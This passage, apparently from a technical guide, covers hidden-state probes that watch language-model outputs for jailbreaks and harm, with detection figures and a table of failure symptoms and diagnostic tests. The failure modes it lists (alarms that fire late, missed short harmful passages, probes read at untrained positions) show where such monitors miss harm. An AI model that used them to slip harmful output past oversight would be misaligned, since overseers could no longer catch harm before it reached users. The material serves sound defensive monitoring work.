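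Using the whole sequence of hidden states worked better. Doda fitted one statistical model to the sequences from harmful prompts and another to those from harmless prompts, then compared how well each explained a new prompt. This caught 97% to 98% of the jailbreaks but also flagged 6% to 15% of the harmless prompts. The earlier states must contain useful information that the original probes couldn't extract. These figures are for complete prompts, but a developer could make the same mistake with half-written responses by training a probe at one position and using it at another.

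### Symptoms, causes and tests

Most bad results have more than one possible cause, and the remedies differ.

| Symptom | Likely causes | Test that tells them apart |
|---|---|---|
| High AUROC, but the first alarm comes after the onset | The threshold is too high, or the probe recognizes only harm already in the text | Lower the threshold and see whether early alarms become more common on harmful texts than on harmless ones |
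| Detection is already good at 0% and rises little | The monitor ignores the response, or the prompt really does determine the outcome | Sample several responses to each prompt and compare scores on the harmful and safe ones |
| Alarms come long before the onset | A real forecast, or a reaction to the topic | Sample continuations from the flagged prefixes and compare the share that turn harmful with the score |
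| Most false alarms are on long texts | More chances to fire, or a score that rises with length | Plot the alarm rate per token against position in harmless texts; a flat rate points to more chances |
| Too much movement | Jitter, or overreaction | Repeat the check with every twentieth score |
| Correct movement, but nearly all of it at the end | The monitor misses early evidence, or there is none | Estimate V by sampling and see whether it moves earlier than the score |
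| Good recall overall, but poor on short harmful passages | The averaging rule, or low scores from the probe | Look at the highest single score in the missed texts |
| High scores throughout harmless prompts | The wording, or a probe reading at positions it wasn't trained on | Train a new probe at those positions and test it on the same prompts |
| Scores are calibrated in testing but too high in live use | Harm is rarer, or the harmless texts are different | Correct the scores for the live rate of harm; if they are still too high, compare scores on harmless test and live texts |
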